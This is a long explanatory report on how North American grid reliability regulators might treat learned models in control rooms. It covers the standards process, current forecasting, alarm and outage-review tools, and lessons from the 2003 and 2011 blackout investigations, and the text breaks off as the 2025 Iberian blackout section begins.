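# How power grid reliability regulators should treat learned models in operator decisions

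## Who decides what in a grid control room, and who regulates it?

System operators are the people who run North America's high-voltage electric grid, minute by minute, from control centres. They watch power flow across a region, order power plants to raise or lower their output, switch lines in and out of service and, as a last resort, cut customers off. They must follow mandatory reliability standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US federal agency, approves them.

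Most control room software is based on the physics of circuits. Control rooms now also use learned models, meaning software whose input-output behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules or physical equations. Forecasting is the established use, and utilities are testing others. So far these models mostly serve as decision support, which means they inform or recommend while a person decides and acts. How regulators should treat them depends a good deal on what that person is deciding and who has legal authority over the decision.

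### Balance, limits and the loss of one element

FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff introduction to the grid, bases its account of operations on two physical facts that make the job hard. First, storing large amounts of electricity is still expensive, so generators have to produce power at the moment customers use it. Second, power spreads over every path open to it, and nobody can direct it down a chosen line, so a change in one place alters flows on lines far away.

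A grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. North America has four interconnections, regions whose generators turn in step to produce 60 cycles per second. When customers draw more power than the plants produce, the energy stored in the spinning machines makes up the difference, so the machines slow down and the frequency falls across the whole interconnection. Controls at the plants respond within seconds, and a central program called automatic generation control then adjusts output to restore the frequency. If the frequency still falls too far, relays cut off blocks of customers, and generators disconnect to avoid damage, which can turn one failure into a cascade.

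Operators must also keep the grid within operating limits, such as the most power a line may carry or the lowest voltage a substation may reach. Some limits come from heat. Current warms a line, the metal expands, and the line sags towards the vegetation below. A line therefore has a normal rating for the load it can carry indefinitely, and often a higher emergency rating for the load it can carry for perhaps two or four hours. Both ratings can change with the air temperature. Other limits guard against voltage collapse or generators falling out of step, and these may apply to a whole group of lines.

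Operators must keep the grid within its limits now and, under the N-1 criterion, also run it so that it could lose its most important generator or transmission facility without warning. After such a loss, FERC staff explain, the grid must remain generally within emergency ratings and stability limits. Operators have to prepare in advance because a relay disconnects a faulted line in a fraction of a second and the power moves to other lines at once, before anyone can react. They therefore spend much of a shift acting on failures that have not happened and usually will not. Meters can't show these potential failures, so operators depend on calculations to identify them, which is why the quality of control-room software matters so much to reliability.

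### From a measurement to an order

The main part of that software is the energy management system (EMS), which collects measurements, raises alarms and runs network analysis. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) catalogued its parts for the US Department of Energy in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*. An invented case shows how they work together.

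Suppose two parallel lines, A and B, feed a city on a hot afternoon. Each carries 600 megawatts (MW) and has an emergency rating of 1,100 MW. The data-collection system, SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), delivers readings of flows, voltages and switch positions every few seconds. Some readings are slightly off, and a few may be missing or plain wrong.

The state estimator computes the most likely voltages and flows across the network by finding the set of voltages that best fits all the readings together. For each meter, it squares the gap between the reading and the value the circuit equations would give for those voltages, then weights the result by the meter's accuracy. The best fit is the set of voltages that makes the sum of these weighted squares as small as possible. A reading that fits badly with its neighbours stands out as a probable error.

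Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. It removes each listed line, transformer or generator in turn and works out where the power would go. A common shortcut for a lost line is:

flow on B after losing A = flow on B now + d × flow on A now

Here d is the share of A's power that would shift to B, which is fixed by the layout of the network. If d is 0.9, losing line A would leave B carrying 600 + 0.9 × 600 = 1,140 MW, which is 40 MW over its emergency rating. Both lines are currently running at little more than half that rating, so an operator looking only at the meters would see no sign of a problem.

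The operator now has to prevent a predicted overload. The usual remedy is redispatch, which means turning down a plant at the far end of the lines and turning up a (normally more expensive) one near the city. If each megawatt moved takes half a megawatt off each line, moving about 42 MW is enough. The operator can also switch a line in or out so that power divides differently. This costs little but can weaken the grid somewhere else, so the operator would first test it in a study tool. The last resort is load shedding, deliberately disconnecting customers, which accepts definite harm to a limited number of people to avoid possible harm to very many. Operators may have only minutes to decide.

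The standards require a Real-time Assessment, an evaluation of present and potential grid conditions, at least every 30 minutes, and many control rooms run the software every few minutes. Each step depends on the one before it, so if the state estimator cannot find a solution, contingency analysis has no current starting point. If the database has a switch position wrong, all later results may be wrong even though they are precise.

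Control room staff still do much of the work of combining results from different tools. Cassiadoro and colleagues found limited correlation between the tools, so staff had to read each output separately and draw their own conclusions. A major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms. Staff also typically judged overall risk without a risk assessment tool. It's easy to see why developers want to use learned models for this work, and why an error would matter.

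### Three registered roles

NERC registers companies by the functions they perform, and three functions matter most in real time. A reliability coordinator oversees a wide area, usually covering several companies' systems. A balancing authority matches supply to demand within its territory and keeps generating capacity in reserve. A transmission operator runs the transmission lines.

In the invented case, the transmission operator would normally spot the overload, the balancing authority would move the generators, and the reliability coordinator would watch for effects on neighbouring systems and could order either of them to act. One organisation can hold several of these roles. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., holds all three.

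The roles also rely on different software. Cassiadoro and colleagues list reliability coordinators and transmission operators as the main users of the state estimator, contingency analysis and stability tools, and balancing authorities as the main users of automatic generation control, market software and energy scheduling. A learned demand forecast and a learned screen for dangerous outages may therefore have different users, sometimes in different companies.

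### The chain of authority

Until 2005, the reliability rules for the US grid were voluntary. The blackout of August 2003, which began in Ohio and spread into Canada and New York, helped to change that. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section, FERC certifies and oversees an independent Electric Reliability Organization, which develops and enforces the standards. FERC chose NERC for this role in 2006.

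NERC develops the reliability standards and submits them to FERC for review, because Congress did not let FERC write them itself. A standard can take effect only if FERC finds it "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest." FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a given subject. It could therefore already order one on learned tools, but the companies that have to follow it would do much of the drafting and voting.

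Section 215 applies to all users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, including the municipal utilities, rural cooperatives and federal power agencies that are mostly exempt from FERC's economic regulation. The statutory definition of that system in the U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* (2014) excludes "facilities used in the local distribution of electric energy", which in practice mostly means lines below 100 kilovolts. *Introduction to the Electric Grid and FERC*, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission slide deck, explains that states have jurisdiction over local distribution and over power plants as facilities, including where companies may build them. If a utility buys one learned tool to suggest switching on both its neighbourhood circuits and its high-voltage lines, it may answer to its state utility commission for the first use and to NERC for the second.

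According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 16, §824o*, states also keep their authority over safety and reliability as long as their rules do not contradict a federal standard, and New York may set stricter rules if they do not reduce reliability elsewhere. The federal scheme does not cover Alaska or Hawaii. Canadian provinces oversee reliability on their side of the border, under standards largely shared with the United States.

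NERC delegates much of the daily work to six regional entities: the Midwest Reliability Organization, the Northeast Power Coordinating Council, ReliabilityFirst, SERC Reliability Corporation, Texas Reliability Entity and the Western Electricity Coordinating Council. They monitor compliance, pursue violations and help analyse grid disturbances.

### How a standard comes about, and what happens to those who break it

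Anyone with an interest can start the process by filing a request. According to Texas RE, industry then drafts the standard, comments on it and votes, and the standard goes to NERC's board and then to FERC. NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) opens the vote to every entity that the standards materially affect and gives each industry segment equal weight, so large utilities cannot simply outvote their customers. A draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) records that a revised standard on how solar, wind and battery plants must ride through disturbances passed in July 2026 with 88.12%, although the Council opposed it.

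Initial ballots rarely pass by such a comfortable margin. The draft of NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) puts their failure rate in 2026 at 82%, about what it has always been. But the failure rate for third ballots has risen to 59%, from 46% before December 2022. NERC staff attribute this partly to the large number of high-priority projects competing for the same experts.

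Standards development can move faster under a FERC order. In July 2026 FERC directed NERC to file one or more standards for data centres and other computing loads (Patel 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The proposal had passed its final ballot by mid-October (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*), and NERC submitted it to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These rules cover computing as a load on the grid, not software in control rooms, but the four months from order to filing suggest that a standard on learned tools would not have to take years. Under rule changes described in a NERC compliance filing, NERC's board can also direct the development of a standard itself if the usual stakeholder process fails to deliver one.

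NERC is also rebuilding the process, and a twice-yearly review will decide which proposals go forward. NERC expects the new system to be fully in place in the second half of 2027, so a request filed now would probably be handled under it. The plan for these changes also includes artificial intelligence tools among the main subjects of standards work for the next three years, though none of the projects it lists has AI in its title.

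Once a standard is in force, enforcement relies largely on documents. More than 1,800 registered entities keep evidence that they comply with over 100 standards, according to *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the Department of Energy in April 2024. NERC and the regional entities check this evidence, in full or by sampling, and companies can also report their own violations. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day, and FERC can review them. They apply to the registered company, not the individual operator. FERC staff point out that Congress did not "outlaw" blackouts, so a blackout is not in itself a violation. A company can have one even if it has met every requirement.

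### Learned models and physics-based ones

Two pieces of software that many control rooms already use show the difference. A power flow calculation, the core of contingency analysis, computes the flow on every line from the power entering and leaving the network at each point. In its simplest form, the flow between two substations equals the difference in their voltage angles (how far the voltage wave at one runs ahead of the other) divided by the line's reactance, which engineers can measure. Engineers derived that relation from circuit theory, and it holds in mild weather and in extreme ice storms, provided the network data are right.

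A load forecast has no such basis, because nobody has an equation for when several million people will turn on their heaters. Developers instead take years of records of temperature, hour, weekday and demand, and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output matches the recorded demand. The resulting model can be very accurate, and there is no purely physical alternative. But its accuracy depends on tomorrow resembling the records in the ways that affect demand.

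The distinction between physical and learned models is not perfectly clean, because engineers also fit some numbers inside physical models to measurements, such as those describing how customers' motors respond when voltage drops. The two kinds of software also supply inputs to each other. When an operator studies this evening's peak, the forecast supplies the demand and the power flow calculation supplies the line flows. If the forecast is 5% low, the calculation will carry that error into every line flow on the screen, and nothing in the circuit equations will flag it.

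Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions in which people use it, as when a forecasting model trained on ordinary winters is used during a cold spell outside the range of its data. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or to miss what it omits, despite contrary evidence. An operator who has seen a model forecast correctly for three hundred days has good reason to trust it on the next one, but that trust may be strongest just when the weather becomes unlike anything in the model's training data.

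## Which learned models already reach operators, and how do they shape a decision?

The damage a wrong output can do depends on where it enters a decision. A forecast helps determine, often a day ahead, which power plants will run, whereas a recommended switching action arrives when someone is already looking at a problem. The table sorts learned tools by role and gives the most advanced stage that public accounts document for each. "Production" means staff use the tool in daily work, and "demonstration" means the developer has a working version for others to try.

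| Role | Input | Output | Who acts on it | Furthest documented stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Weather, past demand, plant readings | Expected load, wind, solar or battery charge | Scheduling staff and market software | Production |
| Alarm sorting and anomaly detection | Alarms, measurements, switch positions | A filtered list, often with an explanation | System operators | Demonstration |
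| Fast screening | The estimated grid state and a list of possible failures | A ranking of which failures to study in full | Analysis software, then system operators | Research |
| Recommending actions | Predicted overloads, network layout | Switching or redispatch options | System operators and day-ahead planners | Production for an optimisation tool, laboratory for learned ones |
| Language work | Procedures, logs, outage requests | Answers, summaries, draft reports | Outage reviewers and engineers | Production |
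| Closed-loop control | Live measurements | A command to equipment | Nobody, unless a person steps in | Research |

### Forecasts and the plants that run

A large steam plant can take many hours to start, so scheduling staff have to commit plants (start them and hold them ready) well before they know what demand will be. The amount they need is roughly:

capacity to commit = forecast load − forecast wind − forecast solar + reserve

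Suppose the forecasts for this evening are 60,000 MW of load, 12,000 MW of wind and 3,000 MW of solar, and the region keeps 3,000 MW in reserve. Staff therefore commit 48,000 MW from other plants. If load then comes in 2,000 MW higher than forecast and wind 2,500 MW lower, the region needs 49,500 MW from those plants and is 1,500 MW short. The reserve could have covered either error alone. By the time the shortfall appears, the operator can only start fast-starting plants, import power and, if those run out, shed load.

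The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, also uses learned models to forecast two newer unknowns. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes one tool that predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold and another that predicts the demand of large flexible loads, meaning big customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. The main forecast is the average of seven models. Averaging cancels errors that differ from model to model, but not errors the models share because they learned from the same records. ERCOT adds a separate neural network for some extreme weather, when learned forecasts are most likely to fail.

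Battery charge matters because a battery that can deliver 100 MW may have enough energy to do so for four hours or for only ten minutes. If the tool overstates the charge before sunset, an operator may count on power that runs out just as solar output fades. ERCOT shows both forecasts on an internal site that staff use to study market problems, so staff can at least question them. Grid operators commonly feed their load forecasts straight into the software that schedules plants, which gives staff less chance to catch a bad forecast.

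*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro's account of a 2026 industry panel, reports that the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) is trying out time-series foundation models to forecast how much spare capacity each balancing authority in its area will have. Developers train these large models in advance on many kinds of data. CAISO is still comparing the results with those of older methods. Khuhro is an executive at the software vendor OATI.

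### Alarms and anomalies

A tool that groups or ranks alarms effectively determines what an operator looks at first during a disturbance. If it ranks a trivial alarm too high, the operator loses some time. Ranking an important alarm too low is worse, because the operator may do nothing and the screen won't show that anything is missing.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with utilities, has a demonstration tool called aLLarMa. According to EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), a user can ask in plain English for all voltage alarms, for example, or for "chattering" alarms that keep switching on and off. The tool returns a table, a diagram of the equipment involved and an explanation from a language model. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and says that this design eliminates hallucinations. The design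 may well stop the model from inventing an alarm, but if the tool misreads the question and leaves out half the relevant alarms, the operator will still see a neat table and a fluent explanation.

In 2026 EPRI added "basic suggested actions" to aLLarMa, a tool for finding alarms, so it now also recommends how to respond to them. Any rule that sorts tools by role will have to account for such updates, since a utility could approve the first version and receive the second.

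ERCOT traced most price anomalies in its real-time market to wrong inputs to its dispatch software, which sets how much each plant should produce. ERCOT checks for these with written rules, and some problems could go undetected for more than six months. In August 2025 it was still developing a learned detector to find them sooner. Nobody has blamed the anomalies for a reliability problem, but they show that wrong numbers can feed an automated process at a competent operator for a long time without anyone noticing. A learned forecast could supply wrong numbers in the same way.

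### Screening failures before the physics runs

A grid with a total of 10,000 lines, transformers and generators has 10,000 possible single failures but almost 50 million possible pairs. No control room can simulate every pair every few minutes. A learned screening model would use the state estimator's result to estimate how severe each failure would be, then send only the worst ones to the physics-based software. Researchers have proposed similar models to screen for stability problems, where a full simulation of each fault takes much longer.

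If such a model flags a harmless failure, the software wastes a little computing time, but if it misses a dangerous one, the software never runs the physics-based calculation for that failure. In the earlier example of lines A and B, the operator would not see the predicted 40 MW overload and would have no reason to move any generation.

The remedy is fairly easy for single failures, because the model can set the order in which the software studies them and the software can still work through the whole list. The software can't study all 50 million pairs, so those the model ranks low will go unstudied. But most pairs go unstudied today as well, because engineers use their judgement to pick which ones to check. A learned screen could therefore add protection if it extends the engineers' list, but could reduce protection if it replaces that list.

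Enthusiasm for this use is ahead of its adoption in control rooms. ERCOT has to limit the scope of some real-time studies because they take so much computing, and it lists learned models only as a potential way to speed them up. Better conventional software can also provide some of the speed. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that TenneT, which operates the Dutch high-voltage grid, made its standard security checks at least ten times faster with a new in-house platform. TenneT built the platform on PowSyBl, an open-source framework for conventional grid analysis. A utility that wants to use a learned screen should probably have to show what the screen would add beyond such an upgrade.

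### Recommended actions

Most work on recommendations concerns switching, which is cheaper than redispatch. Lines meet at a substation on heavy conductors called busbars, and operators can switch a line in or out or move it from one busbar to another. Choosing what to switch is difficult because there are so many combinations. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) uses a simulated grid of 118 substations and 186 lines, which allow up to 2^532 arrangements, or more than 10^160. Operators know a few good moves from experience, and software might find others.

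TenneT already uses such a tool, GridOptions. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes how it recommends switching actions to operators for the next day or later the same day. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room, but one of the TenneT engineers behind GridOptions co-wrote that paper, so the praise isn't independent. GridOptions sets out evidence for and against several options, which its designers hope will make people less likely to accept its advice blindly or to ignore it.

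*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that, as of January 2025, the tool covered only eight substations and was too slow for anything but day-ahead work. The paper also reports that even simple switching strategies could cut line congestion by 10–20%. A longer lead time makes errors easier to catch, because staff have hours to test a proposal before anyone opens a breaker.

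But GridOptions may not be a learned model. Both papers describe an optimisation method that searches through possible actions and scores them against several goals, which doesn't require training data. A regulation that applied to "AI" would probably cover GridOptions because people call it AI, and might miss a statistical load forecast that a utility has used for fifteen years under another name. The definition based on fitted behaviour covers that forecast, but it may leave out some recommendation tools that influence operators just as much.

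Learned recommenders exist in the laboratory. In the AlphaZero demonstration, the software starts when the simulated grid enters an unsafe state. A neural network then guides a search for sequences of switching actions that relieve the overload. The software also runs a contingency analysis on each resulting grid, and a person chooses from the list that remains. *InnOpTEM*, a German research project, is developing four methods for choosing switching actions, including one that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It too serves mainly as decision support.

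Checking a recommendation with physics-based software is a strong safeguard and would catch most proposals that overload another line. It fails when the recommender and the check use the same wrong switch position. It also can't show the operator a better option the recommender missed.

Integration is another obstacle. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, compared switching-optimisation tools and found that only a handful of transmission operators were in the early stages of using machine learning for them. The tools weren't connected to the EMS or SCADA, and their user interfaces were too undeveloped for control rooms. For now, the missing connection offers some protection, because a tool with no link to the control system can't operate a breaker. But someone has to carry data and decisions between systems, which can introduce errors.

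### Language models and planned outages

The most advanced use of language models at a North American grid operator is in outage review. Owners of lines and plants ask permission before they take equipment out of service for maintenance. According to Khuhro, CAISO, the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, receives more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages each day. About 3,000 outages are active at any time. Review takes around 40 hours of staff time per day, or about three and a half minutes per new request.

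OATI and CAISO built and put into production a set of language-model agents, which are programs that carry out several steps towards a goal. Each night, one agent checks more than 500 of the next day's outage requests in under eight minutes. It compares them with past outages, looks for modelling problems and market effects, and flags anything odd for reviewers in the morning. Another agent answers questions about operating procedures and cites the passages it used. A third monitors critical outages as conditions change and sends alerts, so it also serves partly as an alarm tool. Reviewers see the evidence and make the final decision.

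A mistake here would take time to affect the grid. Suppose two owners ask to take out lines that back each other up, and the nightly report flags neither request. A reviewer with hundreds of other requests to check approves both. The next afternoon, the operator has a weaker grid than anyone intended. Contingency analysis should reveal the weakness by then, but it may be too late to reschedule one of the outages, which would have been the cheapest remedy.

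Khuhro works for the company that sells the software, and the account includes many figures for time saved but none for conflicts missed. When an audience member asked how to test for missed events, the panel recommended comparing outputs with older methods, validating the tool separately for each use and each balancing authority, and keeping a person in the loop. This is sensible, but a reviewer is a weaker second check if the report has already drawn the reviewer's attention to other requests.

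The US national laboratories are working on tools closer to real-time decisions. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) introduced eGridGPT, a platform from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies). It combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid on which staff can test an idea first. Its proposed uses include matching SCADA alarms with possible operator actions. eGridGPT remains a laboratory platform, and Choi describes the obstacles in *Control Room of the Future*. Confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of training sets, utilities avoid cloud computing because of security standards, and a model may encounter extreme cases that were absent from its training data.

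Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory are designing agents that call conventional power flow software and repeat the contingency analysis on any action they recommend. The laboratory's Alex Anderson told the 2026 panel that language models sometimes invent types of grid data, or ignore instructions and write a query in the wrong language. An invented data type usually makes a program fail visibly, which is less worrying than a query that runs but retrieves the wrong data.

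Engineers outside the control room also use language models, and their work can affect the grid. EPRI is experimenting with an assistant called Raphson that sets up simulations, studies protective relays and proposes new relay settings. A person approves the scope of each study. If a wrong setting still got through, it could remain in a relay for months until a fault occurred, and the relay would then act in a fraction of a second without human approval.

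Beyond its current practice, ERCOT suggests that language models could one day recommend emergency actions, including load shedding, based on live measurements. It mentions no trial or date.

### Does any tool act without approval?

None of the named tools in production changes the grid on its own. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* places GridOptions and similar tools in "assistance mode", where they supply context and recommendations. CAISO's agents start work without a request, at night or when conditions change, but their output goes to a reviewer. *Market Insight*, from the analyst firm Verdantix, finds that adoption is growing in forecasting and planning but remains limited in real-time autonomous control. There may be experiments with autonomous control that are not publicly known, since utilities have little reason to publicise them.

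Relays and automatic generation control have acted without operator approval for decades, but engineers wrote down the conditions under which they act and can test them one by one. A learned controller would replace those conditions with behaviour fitted during training. PNNL's review of control-room automation includes HADREC, a research project that applies deep reinforcement learning to real-time emergency control. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory paper, that high-consequence uses such as autonomous protection may need a fallback and a manual mode.

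A person can also formally approve a schedule without examining the load forecast that the scheduling software used to produce it. The same person might spend ten minutes studying a recommended switching action, although the forecast probably affects more megawatts on an ordinary day.

More real-time tools are being developed. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding some of them through its Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme.

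### What companies know about their own tools

NERC surveyed the industry in 2024 and received 47 responses, a small fraction of the companies it registers. Respondents scored their use of AI for different tasks from 0 to 5. Some companies had policies on AI, and some had banned it. Respondents were split on whether they would know when a tool was wrong, and some did not know that their forecasting tool was a learned model. The scores are out of date, because the survey came before CAISO's agents and many other developments. The finding about forecasting tools is harder to dismiss, because a company can't monitor a learned model it doesn't know it has, and forecasting is the oldest and most common use of these models.

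The way utilities acquire software helps explain this ignorance. Stewart and colleagues distinguish companies that build their own models from those that buy products or install field devices that already contain them. Smaller utilities mostly buy, and they often lack the bargaining power to have a product changed. Vendors are also adding learned functions to the main control-room systems, including SCADA and the EMS, and INL's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* tracks this trend across platforms. A control room could therefore gain a learned model through a routine upgrade.

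Newer surveys cover more companies but provide less information about control rooms. S&P Global (2026) surveyed IT and business staff at utilities and oil and gas firms and found rapid adoption, sometimes with little planning, and uneven short-term returns. The survey can't show how many system operators have a learned tool on their screens. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, but that inconsistent outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are limiting wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

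## What did past blackout investigations find about tools and the people using them?

Control rooms relied on software long before learned models, and some of that software has failed when operators badly needed it. Official investigators reconstructed, almost minute by minute, the blackouts of 14 August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, 8 September 2011 in the south-western United States and Baja California, and 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal. Their reports provide evidence about how people behave when a conventional tool stops, goes out of date or leaves something out. The investigators did not blame a learned model for any of the three blackouts, and only part of the evidence applies to learned tools.

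### August 2003: two control rooms lose their tools

The 2003 blackout affected an estimated 50 million people, and some parts of the United States were without power for four days. It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was the Midwest ISO (MISO). According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), both organisations lost important tools that afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

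| Time | FirstEnergy | MISO |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | State estimator gives a result with too large an error |
| 13:07 | | Analyst has fixed the error but forgets to turn automatic runs back on |
| 14:14 | Alarm program stops | |
| 14:40 | | Staff find that the state estimator is not running; it then fails again |
| 14:41–14:54 | Main server fails, then the backup | |
| 15:05 | First major line trips | Nobody recognises the trip |
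| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server; alarms stay frozen | |
| 15:32 | Second major line trips | An overload alarm prompts a call to FirstEnergy |
| 15:41 | Third major line trips | Contingency analysis works again, run by hand |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that the computers are not updating | |
| 16:04 | | Both tools run automatically again |
| 16:06 | Fourth major line trips and the cascade begins | |

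FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind it, and no further alarms reached the operators' screens or the printed log. When the main server failed, the system moved the still-stalled program to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. After IT staff restarted the main server, their diagnostics showed every expected process running. They believed they had fixed the problem and did not ask the control room whether the alarms had come back.

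The first firm evidence that an operator had noticed the alarm failure is the call at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, when the operator told IT staff "we've got something seriously sick." NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) puts the delay at more than 90 minutes. One operator's log mentions lost alarms at 14:14, but investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote the entry then or later.

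An alarm system that has failed silently looks the same as one that has detected no problems. FirstEnergy could have set up its EMS to raise an alarm when the alarm program failed, but had not done so. Most of the EMS still worked, and it kept sending valid measurements to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility. FirstEnergy's operators could therefore have found the lost lines by checking screens one at a time, but they saw no need because they thought the alarms were working. Some paper charts in the control room kept scrolling with their pens stuck at the last valid reading, and there is no sign that anyone noticed the flat lines.

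People elsewhere did notice trouble. AEP phoned FirstEnergy at 14:32 to say that a line between the two companies had tripped and come back, but FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from a relay, and the operator replied that with no alarms there was no problem. A minute later, AEP decided to treat some of its evidence as a "fluke". By 15:35, power plants and other control centres were calling, and a FirstEnergy operator suggested that it might be "somebody else's problem". At 15:56, ten minutes before the cascade, PJM warned FirstEnergy that its last big line into the area from the south was overloaded. FirstEnergy replied that AEP "must have lost some major stuff."

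The operators judged incoming reports against an alarm system that had failed. They also rarely told each other what callers had said. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall, staff kept separate handwritten logs, and there was no wall map where several people might have noticed that the same line was out.

MISO's failure began because nobody had linked the status of one line in its area to the state estimator, so the software still treated the line as in service after it had gone out. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the software every five minutes, corrected the line's status by hand, and then went to lunch without turning the trigger back on. More than an hour and a half passed before anyone noticed.

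When staff restarted the automatic runs, the state estimator stopped working again because a second line, Stuart–Atlanta, had tripped at 14:02 and had no link to the software. The line was in PJM's area. A MISO operator mistakenly said it was in service, and an engineer spent about 20 minutes looking for a solution on that assumption before the operator phoned PJM to check. The line's outage contributed to the blackout only by disabling the software that could have shown MISO what was happening in FirstEnergy's area. It had no significant effect on power flows there.

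MISO had another tool, which monitored key groups of lines. After 15:05 its results were obsolete because its model still included the line that FirstEnergy had just lost, so it predicted no overload if the next line failed. MISO had received a signal about the trip, but only as a change in a breaker's position, and an operator would have had to look up which line the breaker belonged to. Staff discovered the trip that evening when they went through the breaker log.

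Better information could have changed the outcome. The first three major lines tripped because they touched overgrown trees, the first while carrying only 44% of its rating. From then on the area was no longer N-1 secure, and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to fix that. Investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line tripped could have averted the blackout. An operator who believes the grid is healthy will not take such a drastic step. But working alarms might not have been enough, since FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis and had not trained its operators on a simulator.

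By the time staff understood the alarm problem, it was too late to repair it safely. They discussed fully restarting the EMS but decided against it because that would have left them with even less information while the grid was precarious.

The task force that investigated the 2003 blackout first called for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties, which Congress authorized in 2005. The ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) also lists recommendations for better operator training and certification, stronger cyber security, and funding that would make NERC independent of the companies it oversees. Investigators noted that the voluntary rules of the time had no detailed requirements for monitoring and testing critical control-room software.

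### September 2011: a correct warning and an incomplete map

Standards had been mandatory for four years when a single line failure led, within 11 minutes, to a blackout for about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California. FERC and NERC (2012) found that the operators were not running the grid in an N-1 secure state, mainly because of weaknesses in planning and in their awareness of real-time conditions. FERC and NERC noted that the 2003 investigators had found the same two weaknesses.

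The line was Arizona Public Service's Hassayampa–North Gila, which carried power west towards San Diego. When it tripped, the power moved at once to other paths, including the Imperial Irrigation District's lower-voltage network. Three of that network's transformers, two of them at the Coachella Valley substation, became heavily overloaded.

One tool had shown part of this danger in advance. As FERC's *Sequence of Events* (2012) records, 44 minutes before the line tripped, Imperial's contingency analysis showed that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the second. The transformers were then running at 83% of their normal rating, and relays would disconnect them at 127%. If the two were the same size, the second would reach that point once it took on about half of the first one's load:

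83% + 0.53 × 83% ≈ 127%

The relay setting was only slightly above the emergency rating of 110%, so the relays acted before operators had time to relieve the overload. FERC and NERC thought the cascade might not have happened if operators had included these transformers in their studies, monitored them actively and set alarms for them. Imperial's software had calculated correctly, so a more accurate tool would have helped little without a better way of getting its result to someone who would act on it.

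Other companies had even less warning. Their state estimators and contingency analysis used models that left out much of what was happening on neighbouring systems. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012) lists a related failure from the day before, when planners did not update the outside networks in their next-day studies, so the studies did not accurately predict the effect of losing the Arizona line. A company could model its own grid precisely and still misjudge its exposure to a failure on another company's grid.

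The omission was partly administrative. Imperial's network ran at 92 kV, and the industry generally treated equipment below 100 kV as unimportant to the bulk grid. The reliability coordinator and the affected companies had not classified the network as part of the bulk system, even though it ran parallel to major transmission lines and picked up their load when they failed.

Some operating limits were also wrong. Engineers had calculated the limits for the Arizona line and for the main path into San Diego without properly studying how automatic protection schemes would respond to a failure. FERC and NERC judged both limits invalid on the day of the blackout. An operator who kept the flow below one of these limits would have seen nothing wrong, because invalid limits look the same on the screen as valid ones.

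The region's reliability coordinator, part of the Western Electricity Coordinating Council, issued no directives during the 11 minutes. It later agreed to a $16 million penalty in the last of six settlements over the blackout (FERC, 2015). Under the 2012 recommendations, companies should share more data, extend their models to neighbouring systems, monitor possible failures constantly, and check that their state estimators and contingency analysis include all critical equipment, whatever its voltage.

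### April 2025: 22 seconds

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years and the first on the European grid caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate it. The causes and timings given here come mainly from the panel's presentation of its findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

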